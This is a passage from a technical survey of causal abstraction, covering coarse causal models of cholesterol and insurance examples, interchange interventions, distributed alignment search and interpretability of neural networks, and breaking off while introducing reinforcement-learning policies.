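The coefficients are only for illustration, and $L$, $H$ and the noise $W$ are independent with variance 1. A diet can raise the total $T$ by one in several ways. Adding one unit of LDL raises the risk by 0.6, adding one unit of HDL lowers it by 0.4, and adding two units of LDL while removing one of HDL raises it by 1.6. In general, if LDL accounts for a share $s$ of the one-unit rise, the risk changes by $s-0.4$, which can be any number.

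No single coarse slope can be right for all these diets. The slope that fits an undisturbed population is 0.1, with a residual variance of 1.5. For the HDL diet, the coarse model predicts a small increase in risk when the risk actually falls. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual risk distributions is still only about 0.08 nats, because risk varies so much between patients.

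### A summary that suits one target

For heart disease alone, replacing the total with $Z=0.6L-0.4H$ easily fixes the problem. Any diet that raises $Z$ by one raises the risk by one, regardless of how it changes $L$ and $H$ individually. The formula for a single target gives this same coarse cause.

But weights that work for one target may not work for another. Adding two units of LDL and three of HDL leaves $Z$ unchanged but raises a laboratory reading of total cholesterol by five. A coarse model of both the reading and the risk therefore needs two variables.

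*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) uses calories as an example of a summary. A dish with $C$ grams of carbohydrate, $F$ of fat and $P$ of protein has $4C+9F+4P$ calories. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat both contain 36 calories. If body weight depends only on calories, the two are interchangeable for predicting weight, but a doctor interested in blood sugar would want to distinguish them.

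These examples concern the *abstract invariance condition*, which allows a summary to merge two detailed states only if they have the same effects on the coarse variables downstream. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that this condition is hard to verify because researchers rarely know the detailed model. Ordinary data compression methods also violate it whenever they discard a detail that affects those downstream variables.

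### Forbidding the ambiguous interventions

One response is to keep total cholesterol but restrict the interventions allowed on it. This works with exact transformations, which only have to hold for a chosen set of interventions. If every allowed diet raises LDL and HDL in the same proportion, raising the total by one unit always has the same effect.

This does not guarantee an exact match. Suppose every allowed diet raises LDL three times as much as HDL. Then $s=0.75$, and each unit the diet adds to the total raises the risk by 0.35. Without intervention, the slope of risk on the total is 0.1, but the coarse model must use the same slope in both cases. The two slopes are equal only when $s=0.5$, so the match is exact only for diets that change LDL and HDL equally.

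Researchers often can't choose the proportion. Economists estimate many effects with an *instrument*, something that changes a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. A randomly assigned diet could be an instrument for cholesterol. Dividing the diet's effect on risk by its effect on total cholesterol gives 0.6 for the LDL diet and $-0.4$ for the HDL diet. Each estimate is correct only for its own diet. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) argues that in many of the social science settings where researchers use instruments, the effect of a treatment with several components probably depends on how the treatment varies. An aggregate has a meaningful effect only if its relation to its components is highly constrained, a problem economists have discussed since the 1950s.

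### Averaging over what naturally occurs

One can define the effect of the total as an average instead of forbidding some diets. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues propose a *natural* intervention in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (2024). To set the total to $t$, the experimenter gives each patient a combination of LDL and HDL drawn at random from those found among people whose total is already $t$.

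The effect of a natural intervention can be read directly from observational data, provided nothing confounds the components with the target. The proof takes one line. If $x$ stands for the components and $\bar x$ for their total,

$$P(y\mid \mathrm{do}(\bar x))=\sum_x P(y\mid x)\,P(x\mid\bar x)=P(y\mid\bar x).$$

Nobody needs to know how each component affects the target. For independent components with effects $\alpha_1,\alpha_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2$, the slope is

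$$\frac{\alpha_1\sigma_1^2+\alpha_2\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}.$$

For cholesterol, this is $(0.6-0.4)/2=0.1$. Zhu and colleagues also show that an experimenter can get the same slope without random draws by dividing a shift among the components in proportion to their variances. Here that means adding half a unit of each kind of cholesterol.

The drawback is that the answer depends on the population. If LDL had a variance of 4 and HDL a variance of 1, the slope would be 0.4. If the variances were swapped, it would be $-0.2$. Total cholesterol would then be harmful in the first population and protective in the second, even though LDL and HDL each affect the heart in the same way in both. Zhu and colleagues accept this dependence on context in order to have a usable definition.

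In some systems, a physical process averages over the detailed states. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a gas in equilibrium. Whether someone measures its volume or sets it, the molecules are equally likely to be in any of the detailed states compatible with that volume. Blood has no comparable process that redistributes cholesterol after a change of diet, so a population average may not describe any treatment a doctor could prescribe.

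### Projected abstractions

Xia and Bareinboim's 2025 paper builds a similar average into the coarse model itself. Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. The probability that a claim succeeds is 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 but 0.1 under plan 2. Half of each company's customers have a cheap plan. At the first company, 80% of these cheap-plan customers have plan 1, and at the second, 80% have plan 2.

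An analyst who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive merges plans 1 and 2, which violates the abstract invariance condition. A *projected abstraction* handles this by splitting the plan into a part that the coarse model keeps and a part that it treats as noise. The kept part is the price category, and the hidden part is which of the cheap plans the customer has. A reconstruction function $\delta$ puts them back together:

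$$\delta(\text{cheap},1)=\text{plan }1,\qquad \delta(\text{cheap},2)=\text{plan }2,\qquad \delta(\text{expensive},\cdot)=\text{plan }3 .$$

The coarse equation for claims first reconstructs the plan and then applies the detailed equation. When someone sets the category to cheap, the model draws the hidden part from its usual distribution at that customer's company. A claim then succeeds with probability $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$ at the first company and 0.26 at the second. If each company has half the customers, the overall probability is 0.5. (The paper gives 0.596, because it weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3 even though its model makes them equally likely.)

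The company now affects claims even when the price category is fixed, because it indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. The coarse graph therefore needs an arrow from company to claim that the detailed graph doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues find the same for chains of aggregated variables. A chain remains a chain under natural interventions only if the first coarse variable is independent of the last given the middle one. Otherwise it needs an extra arrow.

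Xia and Bareinboim work with variables that take finitely many values, but the reconstruction carries over to cholesterol. Keep the total $T$ and let the hidden part be the difference $D=L-H$. Then $L=(T+D)/2$ and $H=(T-D)/2$, and substituting these into the equation for risk gives

$$\text{risk}=0.1T+0.5D+W .$$

With equal variances, $D$ is independent of $T$, so we can treat it as part of the noise. The residual variance is 1.5 because $D$ adds 0.5 to $W$'s variance of 1.

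Xia and Bareinboim prove that their construction agrees with the detailed model on every question one can ask in coarse terms, including counterfactual ones. This guarantee is limited because they define the detailed counterpart of a coarse intervention as the average. Someone who buys plan 2 still has a 0.1 chance of a successful claim, whatever the coarse model predicts for cheap plans. They also acknowledge that one can choose the distribution of the hidden part in many ways, and each gives a different coarse model.

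### Confounding that depends on the experimenter

Zhu and colleagues show that with aggregated variables, a treatment's effect in an experiment can differ from its association with the outcome in observational data because of how the experimenter carried out the intervention. Researchers usually suspect a hidden common cause when they see such a difference.

The example has two identical shops, each selling two products. Suppose the prices are 1 and 3, and the sales $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent with variance 1. The owners want to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold, $\bar X=X_1+X_2$. In past records, the slope of revenue on total sales is 2.

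The first owner carries out a natural intervention and finds a slope of 2, as in the records. The second lets the cheap product sell as usual and advertises the expensive one until the total reaches the desired level. Every extra item then brings in 3. Both owners can write a correct equation for revenue:

$$\text{revenue}=2\bar X+(X_2-X_1)=3\bar X-2X_1 .$$

The remainder $X_2-X_1$ in the first equation is independent of total sales, but the remainder $-2X_1$ in the second is correlated with them, as it would be if a hidden variable affected both sales and revenue. The second owner would find no such variable, because the sales are independent of each other and determine the revenue completely.

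A third owner might sell only the cheap product. Revenue then equals total sales exactly, whereas in the records revenue varies between days with the same total. No coarse equation can produce both results, even with a hidden common cause, because its noise term would have to affect revenue in the records but not in the experiment.

Cholesterol works in the same way. The equation for risk has at least three correct forms:

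$$\text{risk}=0.6T-H+W=-0.4T+L+W=0.1T+0.5(L-H)+W .$$

Each form corresponds to a different assumption about what stays fixed when the total changes. A diet that doesn't change HDL gives a slope of 0.6, and one that doesn't change LDL gives $-0.4$. Zhu and colleagues show that any other slope is also possible, with a remainder whose correlation with the total can be arbitrarily strong. So when a trial of a cholesterol drug disagrees with population data, it makes sense to check which components the drug changed before looking for a confounder.

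Conversely, the choice of intervention can hide real confounding. Suppose the full prices are 2 and 6, and the shop also sells both products at a promotional price of 1. Each promotional sale leads the customer to buy one more of the same item at full price, and there are no other full-price sales. Promotions are then a common cause of full-price sales and revenue. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now full-price sales, with variance 1 as before, revenue is $3X_1+7X_2$. Its slope on total full-price sales is 5, and the residual variance is 8.

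Now the owner sets full-price sales directly, while promotional sales continue as before. If the owner divides the increase equally between the products, the slope is only 4, which reveals the confounding. But if three quarters of the increase goes to the expensive product, the slope is 5, as in the records. The owner can also match the variance by moving a random number of sales (with mean 0 and variance 0.375) from one product to the other. The distribution of revenue for each sales total is then the same as in the records.

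Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unequal full prices, an intervention like this exists exactly when the variance of revenue at a fixed sales total is at least the variance of the promotional revenue. If both full prices were 4, revenue in the records would be exactly five times total sales, and no intervention could match that, because promotional revenue would still vary by itself. As they suggest, an owner could use such an intervention to predict its effects from past records, but the owner would have to know a good deal about the detailed model to design it. Under the intervention, the sales mix makes up for the revenue that promotions contributed to the records, so the agreement doesn't show that promotions have no influence.

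### Can convenient noise hide a wrong mechanism?

In these examples, whether the coarse model fits depends partly on how the components vary. Beckers and Halpern object to exact transformations because a convenient distribution can hide real differences. Their example uses two unrelated models, which could be of a lamp and an election. In each model, the noise takes a single value with certainty, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. One summary map sends every state of the lamp to the actual election result, and another sends every election result to the actual state of the lamp, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

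Beckers and Halpern's stricter test, which requires a match for every distribution of the detailed model's noise, doesn't exclude the pair of lamp and election models, although they write that it does. Whatever distribution the lamp's noise has, the summary map still returns the actual election result, and the election model can reproduce that result with its own noise held fixed. A condition they add later, that the summary map be surjective, does exclude the pair, because this map has only one output and the election could have gone either way.

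Gaussian noise can also hide a reversal like the one in the drug trial. Suppose the detailed model is

$$Y=Z+U\ \text{ if } Z<0,\qquad Y=Z-U\ \text{ if } Z\ge0,$$

where $U$ is a standard normal variable, and suppose the coarse model is $Y=Z+R$ with $R$ also standard normal. Under any hard intervention on $Z$, the two models give the same distribution for $Y$, because $U$ and $-U$ have the same distribution. But if $U=1$, changing $Z$ from $-1$ to 1 leaves $Y$ at 0 in the detailed model, while in the coarse model $Y$ always rises by 2. If $U$ had a mean of 1, even the distributions would disagree.

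The exact single-cause solution for linear Gaussian models doesn't have this weakness. In Proposition D.3, Kekić and colleagues connect it to a constructive causal abstraction, which requires agreement for every value of the noise. The formulas from the derivation show why it holds. If the noise takes the values $u_\Omega$ and $u_0$ and the shift is $i$, the detailed model gives

$$Z=\omega_1^\top u_\Omega+\omega_1^\top i,\qquad Y=\alpha Z+a^\top u_0 .$$

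The coarse model gives exactly the same values if its noise terms $R_1$ and $R_0$ satisfy $R_1=\omega_1^\top u_\Omega$ and $\beta+R_0=a^\top u_0$. As before, the noise of the candidate causes must be independent of the target's noise, so that $R_1$ and $R_0$ are independent.

Total cholesterol can fail this requirement. Let $L_0$ and $H_0$ be the LDL and HDL levels before the diet, and set $R_1=L_0+H_0$ and $R_0=0.5(L_0-H_0)+W$. If diets change LDL and HDL equally, the coarse model with slope 0.1 also agrees with the detailed one for every value of the noise. But $R_1$ and $R_0$ are independent only because LDL and HDL have equal variances. If the variance of LDL rose to 4, the covariance of $R_1$ and $R_0$ would be 1.5, and a coarse model with independent noise would no longer fit. With the weighted sum $0.6L-0.4H$, the remainder is just $W$, so the coarse model fits whatever the variances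 are.

In another example from Beckers and Halpern, the intervention map, rather than the noise, hides the difference. In one model $X_1$ determines $X_2$, and in the other the two are unrelated. If experimenters may set only $X_1$ in the first model, and must set both variables to the same value in the second, every allowed intervention has the same result in both models for every value of the noise, even though $X_1$ causes $X_2$ only in the first. Kekić and colleagues' solution does not allow a free choice of intervention map, because the effect of shifts on the coarse cause determines $\omega_1$.

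Even so, two different detailed models can have the same exact coarse model. Compare the four-variable chain, with coefficients 0.5, 0.8 and 2, with a model that has the same equation for $Y$ but in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ don't affect each other and

$$X_3=0.4X_1+0.8X_2+U_3+i_3 .$$

The chain and the second model both have the coarse cause $Z=X_3$, the intervention weights $(0.4,\,0.8,\,1)$ and the slope 2, and they give the same $Z$ and $Y$ for every value of the noise and every shift. The difference between them is harmless to someone who can only shift the variables and cares only about $Y$. But with $X_2$ held fixed, a unit shift on $X_1$ raises $Y$ by 0.8 in the second model and has no effect on $Y$ in the chain.

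## How are neural networks compared with coarse causal models?

Anyone who has a trained neural network's weights has all its equations and can set any variable to any value, whereas nobody has the full equations for a patient's heart or a brain. The detailed model of a network is therefore perfectly known, as Lorenz and Tull note, but people lack a coarse model they can follow. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for such models inside networks, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose causal abstraction as the field's theoretical foundation.

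### A forward pass as a causal model

A network turns an input into an output in a *forward pass*, one layer after another. Each activation (the number a unit produces) is a variable, and each layer defines the equations for its units. These equations contain no noise, so the input determines every activation, and the only randomness comes from the choice of input.

Parts of the linear Gaussian theory carry over to neural networks. A linear summary map corresponds to a weighted sum of activations, and a shift corresponds to adding a vector to a layer's activations during the forward pass, which interpretability researchers call *steering*. But two of the theory's assumptions fail. The units don't have their own independent noise, and most networks aren't linear because they apply functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

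A small network without ReLU shows what the formulas for a single coarse cause say about activations. It has two layers of two units and a *skip connection*, which carries the first layer's activations past the second layer and adds them back in at the output:

$$h_2=Wh_1,\qquad y=w^\top(h_1+h_2),\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Take all four units as candidate causes and $y$ as the target. The summary map contains direct effects on the target, so it weights both layers by $w$, and the coarse cause is the sum of all four activations, with slope 1. The intervention map contains total effects. For $h_2$ these are again $w$, but a shift on $h_1$ also reaches the output through $h_2$, which gives the weights

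$$w+W^\top w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This vector is the total gradient of the output with respect to $h_1$. If $h_1=(2,1)$, then $h_2=(1,2)$ and $y=6$. Adding one unit to the first activation changes the layers to $h_1=(3,1)$ and $h_2=(1.5,3)$, which raises the output by 2.5 to 8.5. Someone who looked only at the summary weights would expect a rise of 1. They would also expect shifting the first layer by $(1,-1)$ to leave the output unchanged, but it raises the output by 1.5.

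The network's lack of noise also causes two problems. First, if $h_1=(a,b)$, then $h_2=(0.5a,\,a)$ and $y=2.5a+b$, so $2.5a+b$ computed from the first layer alone predicts the output as well as the sum of all four activations does. Only an intervention on $h_2$ can distinguish them. Second, the target has no residual variance once the cause is known. The Gaussian formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence divides by that variance, so it can't be applied without adding noise to the network.

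Leaving the first layer out of the candidate block creates confounding. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent across inputs, each with variance 1, and the coarse cause is $Z=w^\top h_2=1.5a$. The skip connection makes $a$ a common cause of $Z$ and the output $y=Z+a+b$. Shifting $h_2$ gives a slope of 1 for $y$ against $Z$, but the slope across ordinary inputs is $3.75/2.25\approx1.67$. Many modern networks have a skip connection around every layer, so a correlation between one layer's activations and the output is weak evidence about what that layer does.

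With ReLU, a single intervention map no longer works for every input. If $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh_1)$, small shifts to $h_1$ have weights $(2.5,\,1)$ when $a$ is positive. When $a$ is negative, the second layer stays at zero, so the weights are $(1,\,1)$.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Most tests of coarse models in networks use an *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of the network's internal state on one input, the *base*, with the state of that same part on another input, the *source*. A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S=x_1+x_2$ and then adds $x_3$. The base $(1,3,5)$ has $S=4$ and output 9, and the source $(4,5,6)$ has $S=9$ and output 15. In the coarse model, replacing the base's $S$ with the source's gives $9+5=14$.

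The researcher then does the same in the network, copying the activations that might hold $S$ from the source run to the base run. If the output is 14, the hypothesis has passed one test. The output would instead be 12 if those activations held only $x_1$, 15 if they held the whole sum, and 9 if the network didn't use them.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the two models give the same output. For $n$ pairs of base $b$ and source $s$,

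$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{(b,s)}\mathbf 1\big[\text{network output after the swap}=\text{coarse output after the swap}\big].$$

When base and source are always the same input, this measure equals accuracy on the task. Geiger and colleagues treat it as one of a family of measures that differ in how outcomes are compared, which interventions are included and how often, and whether the result is an average or a worst case.

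Researchers copy activations from real inputs because they know what those activations should represent. If the first two numbers in the source are 4 and 5, the copied activations should represent 9. An arbitrary vector has no such meaning in the coarse model. However, activations can't represent $S$ if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of $S$.

Swaps and steering can therefore give different results. In the small network, $h_2$ is always a multiple of $(0.5,\,1)$. Adding $(2,-1)$ to it raises the output by 1, although no input moves $h_2$ in that direction. Swapping the component of $h_2$ along that direction changes nothing, because the component is zero on every input. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that steering may show how to control a network without showing how it computes its answers.

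Deleting activations is another common test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, associates deletion with whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and swaps with whether it is sufficient. Deletion can't establish which value the component holds, and the 14 in the addition example depends on that value.

These tests compare outputs input by input, whereas the linear Gaussian theory compares distributions. As in the drug trial, two models can match in distribution and still disagree about individual cases. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability claims by the levels of Pearl's causal ladder, which are, from lowest to highest, association, intervention and counterfactuals. A match between distributions under shifts is at the intervention level, while a swap is at the counterfactual level because it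 concerns what would have happened on a particular input.

For a given intervention, the input-by-input comparison is therefore stricter. The coarse algorithm also has no noise, so one can't inflate the noise variance to make a wrong cause fit. However, a perfect score applies only to the swaps tested, and the usual accuracy measure ignores any difference that doesn't change the final answer.

### A network in tilted coordinates

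Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how a swap can fail even when the right variables are present. It takes two inputs that are 0 or 1 and should answer true only if both are 1. Its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2,\qquad\text{true if } h_1+h_2>1.8 .$$

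Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are single units. The network gets all four inputs right, but it fails a test of the obvious hypothesis that $h_1$ holds $x_1$ and $h_2$ holds $x_2$. The test uses $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,1)$ as the source, and replaces the base's first variable with the source's. The coarse model then has two ones and outputs true. The network has $h_1=0.60$ from the source and $h_2=0.94$ from the base, which add up to 1.54, so it outputs false.

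That is the only failure among the 16 possible swaps of $h_1$, so the wrong hypothesis scores 94%. A coarse model that always answered false would score 75%. An accuracy therefore means little unless we know what a wrong hypothesis or a constant answer would score on the same swaps.

Swapping a direction instead of a unit solves this problem. The combination $0.94h_1+0.34h_2$ equals $x_1$, and $-0.34h_1+0.94h_2$ equals $x_2$. Replacing only the first combination turns the base state $(-0.34,\,0.94)$ into $(0.60,\,1.28)$. The sum is 1.88, and the network correctly outputs true.

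Both combinations use both units. The earlier result that two coarse variables can't share a detailed variable doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when an experimenter sets a coarse variable by fixing every unit in it. Here the experimenter changes the value along one direction and leaves the value along the perpendicular direction unchanged. In the rotated coordinates, each coarse variable again has its own coordinate. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 framework extends the definition of an exact transformation to cover such interventions.

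### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which the 2023 paper introduces, learns it. Let $Q$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Swapping the subspace they span gives

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+QQ^\top\,(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}}).$$

So the swap is a shift, but its size and direction depend on the pair of inputs, whereas a steering vector is the same for all of them. The researcher proposes a coarse algorithm, picks a layer and a value of $k$, and then proceeds as follows:

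1. Draw base and source inputs, and compute the coarse model's output after the swap.
2. Swap the corresponding subspace in the network and run the rest of the forward pass.
3. Adjust $Q$ by a small step that makes the coarse model's output more probable in the network. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. After many such steps, measure the interchange intervention accuracy.

Targeted causal reduction also learns linear weights by gradient descent, but it learns the coarse mechanism along with them. In DAS, the researcher supplies the mechanism and searches only for where the network might implement it.

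The main test task in the 2023 paper is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of symbols, and the answer is true if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. For example, AABB and ABCD are true, and ABCC is false. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solves the task perfectly and looked for three coarse models in it. The table gives the best accuracy over several network and subspace sizes.

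| What the coarse variables hold | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| The first symbol | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Chance is about 0.5. In the first layer, the network behaves as if it holds the two comparisons, and by the third layer it has probably combined them into the answer. A brute-force search over groups of whole units reached only 0.60 for the two comparisons, so a researcher who searched only whole units would have missed them. The figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the swaps used for training, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

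Geiger and colleagues also tested how much accuracy the search could produce on its own by applying it to networks with random weights, which perform the task at chance level. The search did no better than chance in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. Results from a wide network are therefore more convincing when compared with those from a random network of the same width.

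The second task was to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses the direction. The network was BERT, an early language model, which they fine-tuned for the task. In layer 9, DAS found subspaces for the presence of negation and for whether one word implies the other, with an accuracy of 1.00. (The paper prints identical brute-force results for both tasks, probably by mistake, so the size of the improvement over that baseline is uncertain here.)

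In BERT, Geiger and colleagues could split the learned subspace for "one word implies the other" into parts that held the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. So the network was storing both taxi and car, and had apparently not yet computed the relation between them. Accuracy on the same check stayed at chance for the equality network, which suggests that it had computed whether the symbols matched. A coarse variable can therefore pass every swap and still misrepresent how far the computation has progressed.

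### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

Coarse models rarely pass every swap. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret a coarse model that passes 70% of them. It could be roughly right on all inputs, or exactly right on some and useless on others.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. At every layer, they tested seven coarse models, each with one intermediate variable: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. Each variable could occupy 256 directions in a space of 4,608 dimensions (six tokens with 768 activations each).

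Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 only their total was left. The change between these layers was gradual, and no model that used the sum of two numbers fitted perfectly. The model with the sum of the first two fitted better than those with other pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't use the third number while processing the second. The model with the total scored 100% at every layer, but it is trivial because it requires only that something in the network determine the output, as the final activations of any network do.

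Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different inputs have different coarse models. In a *combined* model, each input belongs to one of the simple models, and the variables of the others are switched off. Inputs that fit none of them go to the trivial model. The *strength* of the combined model is the share of inputs that don't, so with $n$ inputs of which $n_0$ are trivial,

$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{n_0}{n}.$$

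To assign inputs to simple models, the procedure tests every swap between every pair of inputs. For each simple model, it ranks the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed and adds them in that order while the average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest resulting set to its model, then repeats on the remaining inputs.

At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the accuracy threshold was high. This also happened in a second task, where the network computes the truth value of expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, with a threshold of 100%, one combination covered 75% of the inputs, while its components alone covered 50% or less. Another covered 88%, while its components covered less than half. At a threshold of 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs,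 so a researcher using that threshold could not have chosen between them by coverage.

The small skip-connection network with ReLU suggests why this can work. One set of weights is right when the first activation is positive and another when it is negative, so two linear coarse models together describe the network better than either alone. There, the sign of the activation determines which model fits an input. Pîslar and colleagues instead assign inputs to models by whether the swaps succeed, and they count only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model, so a high score is partly a result of the selection. The score would be more convincing if somebody could describe what the inputs in each group have in common and predict the group of a new input.

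All these methods need someone to propose the algorithm first. Saulus and colleagues try to avoid this step. They prove that a causal discovery algorithm can recover a coarse model without supervision when a few hidden factors give the detailed graph a low-rank structure. They also apply it to a network that solves an arithmetic task, but can judge the result only qualitatively.

### From units to behaviour

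The same network can have several correct descriptions, from single units up to its overall behaviour. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper has a compact example that returns the larger of two positive numbers:

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad y_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad \text{output}=\tfrac12(y_1+y_2+y_3).$$

For inputs 5 and 3, the units take the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The paper reduces this network to an algorithm in three steps. The first drops $y_3$ and computes its contribution directly from the inputs. The second merges $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable. The third merges that variable's values so that it records only which input is larger. The resulting algorithm compares the two inputs and returns the larger one. These three kinds of step are enough to build any summary that gives each coarse variable its own group of units.

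Geiger and colleagues present every step as exact, but the last one isn't. With $(5,3)$ as the base and $(1,9)$ as the source, swapping the merged variable gives different outputs in the algorithm and the network. In the algorithm, the source indicates that the second number is larger, so the output is the base's second number, 3. In the network, $y_1$ and $y_2$ become 0 and 8, so the output is $\tfrac12(0+8+5+3)=8$. The algorithm describes what the network returns but not how the network computes it. The network uses the difference $D=|x_1-x_2|=y_1+y_2$. An algorithm that computes $D$ and returns $\tfrac12(D+x_1+x_2)$ matches the network under this swap and every other one.

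With this correction, the levels line up:

| Description | In the example | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Units | $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ and their weights | Implementation |
| Subspace | The direction that holds $y_1+y_2$ | Algorithm and representation |
| Algorithm | Find $D$, then halve $D+x_1+x_2$ | Algorithm and representation |
| Behaviour | Return the larger number | Computation |

The last column follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, how it represents and processes the information, and what physical parts carry this out. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend these levels to interpretability researchers and illustrate them with a cash register. A cash register adds numbers, which it could represent in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and its parts could be gears or silicon. They find that most interpretability work has concentrated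 on the third level, implementation, which for deception means looking for the circuits that produce it. Less work has gone into the first, computational level, where a researcher would ask what counts as lying for a model and what purpose lying serves.

Marr's computational level is therefore broader than the table's behaviour level, which covers only the function from inputs to outputs. In causal terms, behaviour is a model with two variables and one arrow. Any algorithm that gives the right answers matches at the behaviour level, including the incorrect algorithm for finding the larger of two numbers. Explanation methods that fit a simple model to a network's outputs also depend only on behaviour. LIME, one of the best known, gives the same explanation for two networks with the same behaviour, whatever happens inside them.

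He and colleagues want the levels to constrain each other, and exact transformations make this precise. Exact transformations compose, so if a subspace description is an exact transformation of the units, and an algorithm is an exact transformation of that description, then the algorithm is also an exact transformation of the units. The rotation in DAS loses no information, so including it in this chain adds no error. In the other direction, a behaviour limits which algorithms are possible but rarely leaves only one.

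When each step is approximate, the errors can add up. Suppose a subspace description matches the network on 95% of swaps, and an algorithm matches the subspace description on 90%. The algorithm then matches the network on at least 85%. If the answers are only true or false, the two errors can cancel, and the algorithm could match the network on as many as 95%. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* proves a bound of this kind for its own error measure, and Rischel and Weichwald require any good measure to satisfy one. The proof assumes that the upper step is tested on the interventions that the lower step produces. If the 90% came from a different mix of swaps, the algorithm could match the network on fewer than 85%.

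The bound on the total error also depends on whether the error comes before or after the exact summary. Beckers and colleagues show that if an exact summary comes first and the coarse model is then off by at most $\alpha$, the total error is at most $\alpha$. If the detailed model is off by at most $\alpha$ and an exact summary follows, the bound is $k\alpha$. For a linear summary and Euclidean distances, $k$ is the largest factor by which the summary can stretch a vector. The coarse cause of the skip-connection network is the sum of four activations, so $k=2$, and an error vector of length 0.1 in the activations can become an error of 0.2 in the cause.

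Within a single coarse model, however, getting the effect along each arrow right doesn't guarantee getting the effect along the whole path right. Zennaro and colleagues construct a model that has no error for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ or of $Y$ on $Z$, but a nonzero error for the effect of $X$ on $Z$. This is a reason to test a network by swapping several variables at once as well as one at a time. But the number of tests grows quickly. Hierarchical equality with three symbols has 81 inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources.

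Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe networks with three kinds of causal model: circuits (the parts of a network that produce a behaviour), representations and interpretations. Representations and interpretations each summarise a circuit. One circuit can have several interpretations, and one interpretation can have many circuits, so Sun and Toneva compare sets of circuits. Two interpretations are equivalent if the same circuits implement both. Their method estimates equivalence without knowing either interpretation. It makes variants of each network that keep the network's algorithm, then checks whether activations are more alike among one network's variants than between the two networks' variants.

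They tested it on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. All 600 networks solved the task with at least 96% accuracy, so their behaviour alone would hardly have distinguished them.

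## Can one coarse cause explain what a trained control policy does?

The networks in the previous section take one input and give one answer. A network that controls a robot acts many times in a row, and each action changes its next input. Such networks are usually trained by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. At every time step, the network receives the state of its environment and outputs an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The rule the network learns for choosing actions is its *policy*, and one run of the task is an *episode*.

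To explain why a policy does well in some episodes and badly in others, Kekić and colleagues (2025) look for a single coarse cause of the reward. They treat the whole episode as the detailed model and use the consistency loss from targeted causal reduction. They don't test the network's internal activations, which is another possible approach.

### An episode as a detailed model

The states and actions at every time step are the candidate causes, and the target $Y$ is the sum of the rewards. The policy chooses an action $A_t$, but the simulator carries out $A_t+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is drawn from a Gaussian. This is a shift intervention, since the policy still responds to the state and the simulator only adds $\delta_t$ to the action it chooses.

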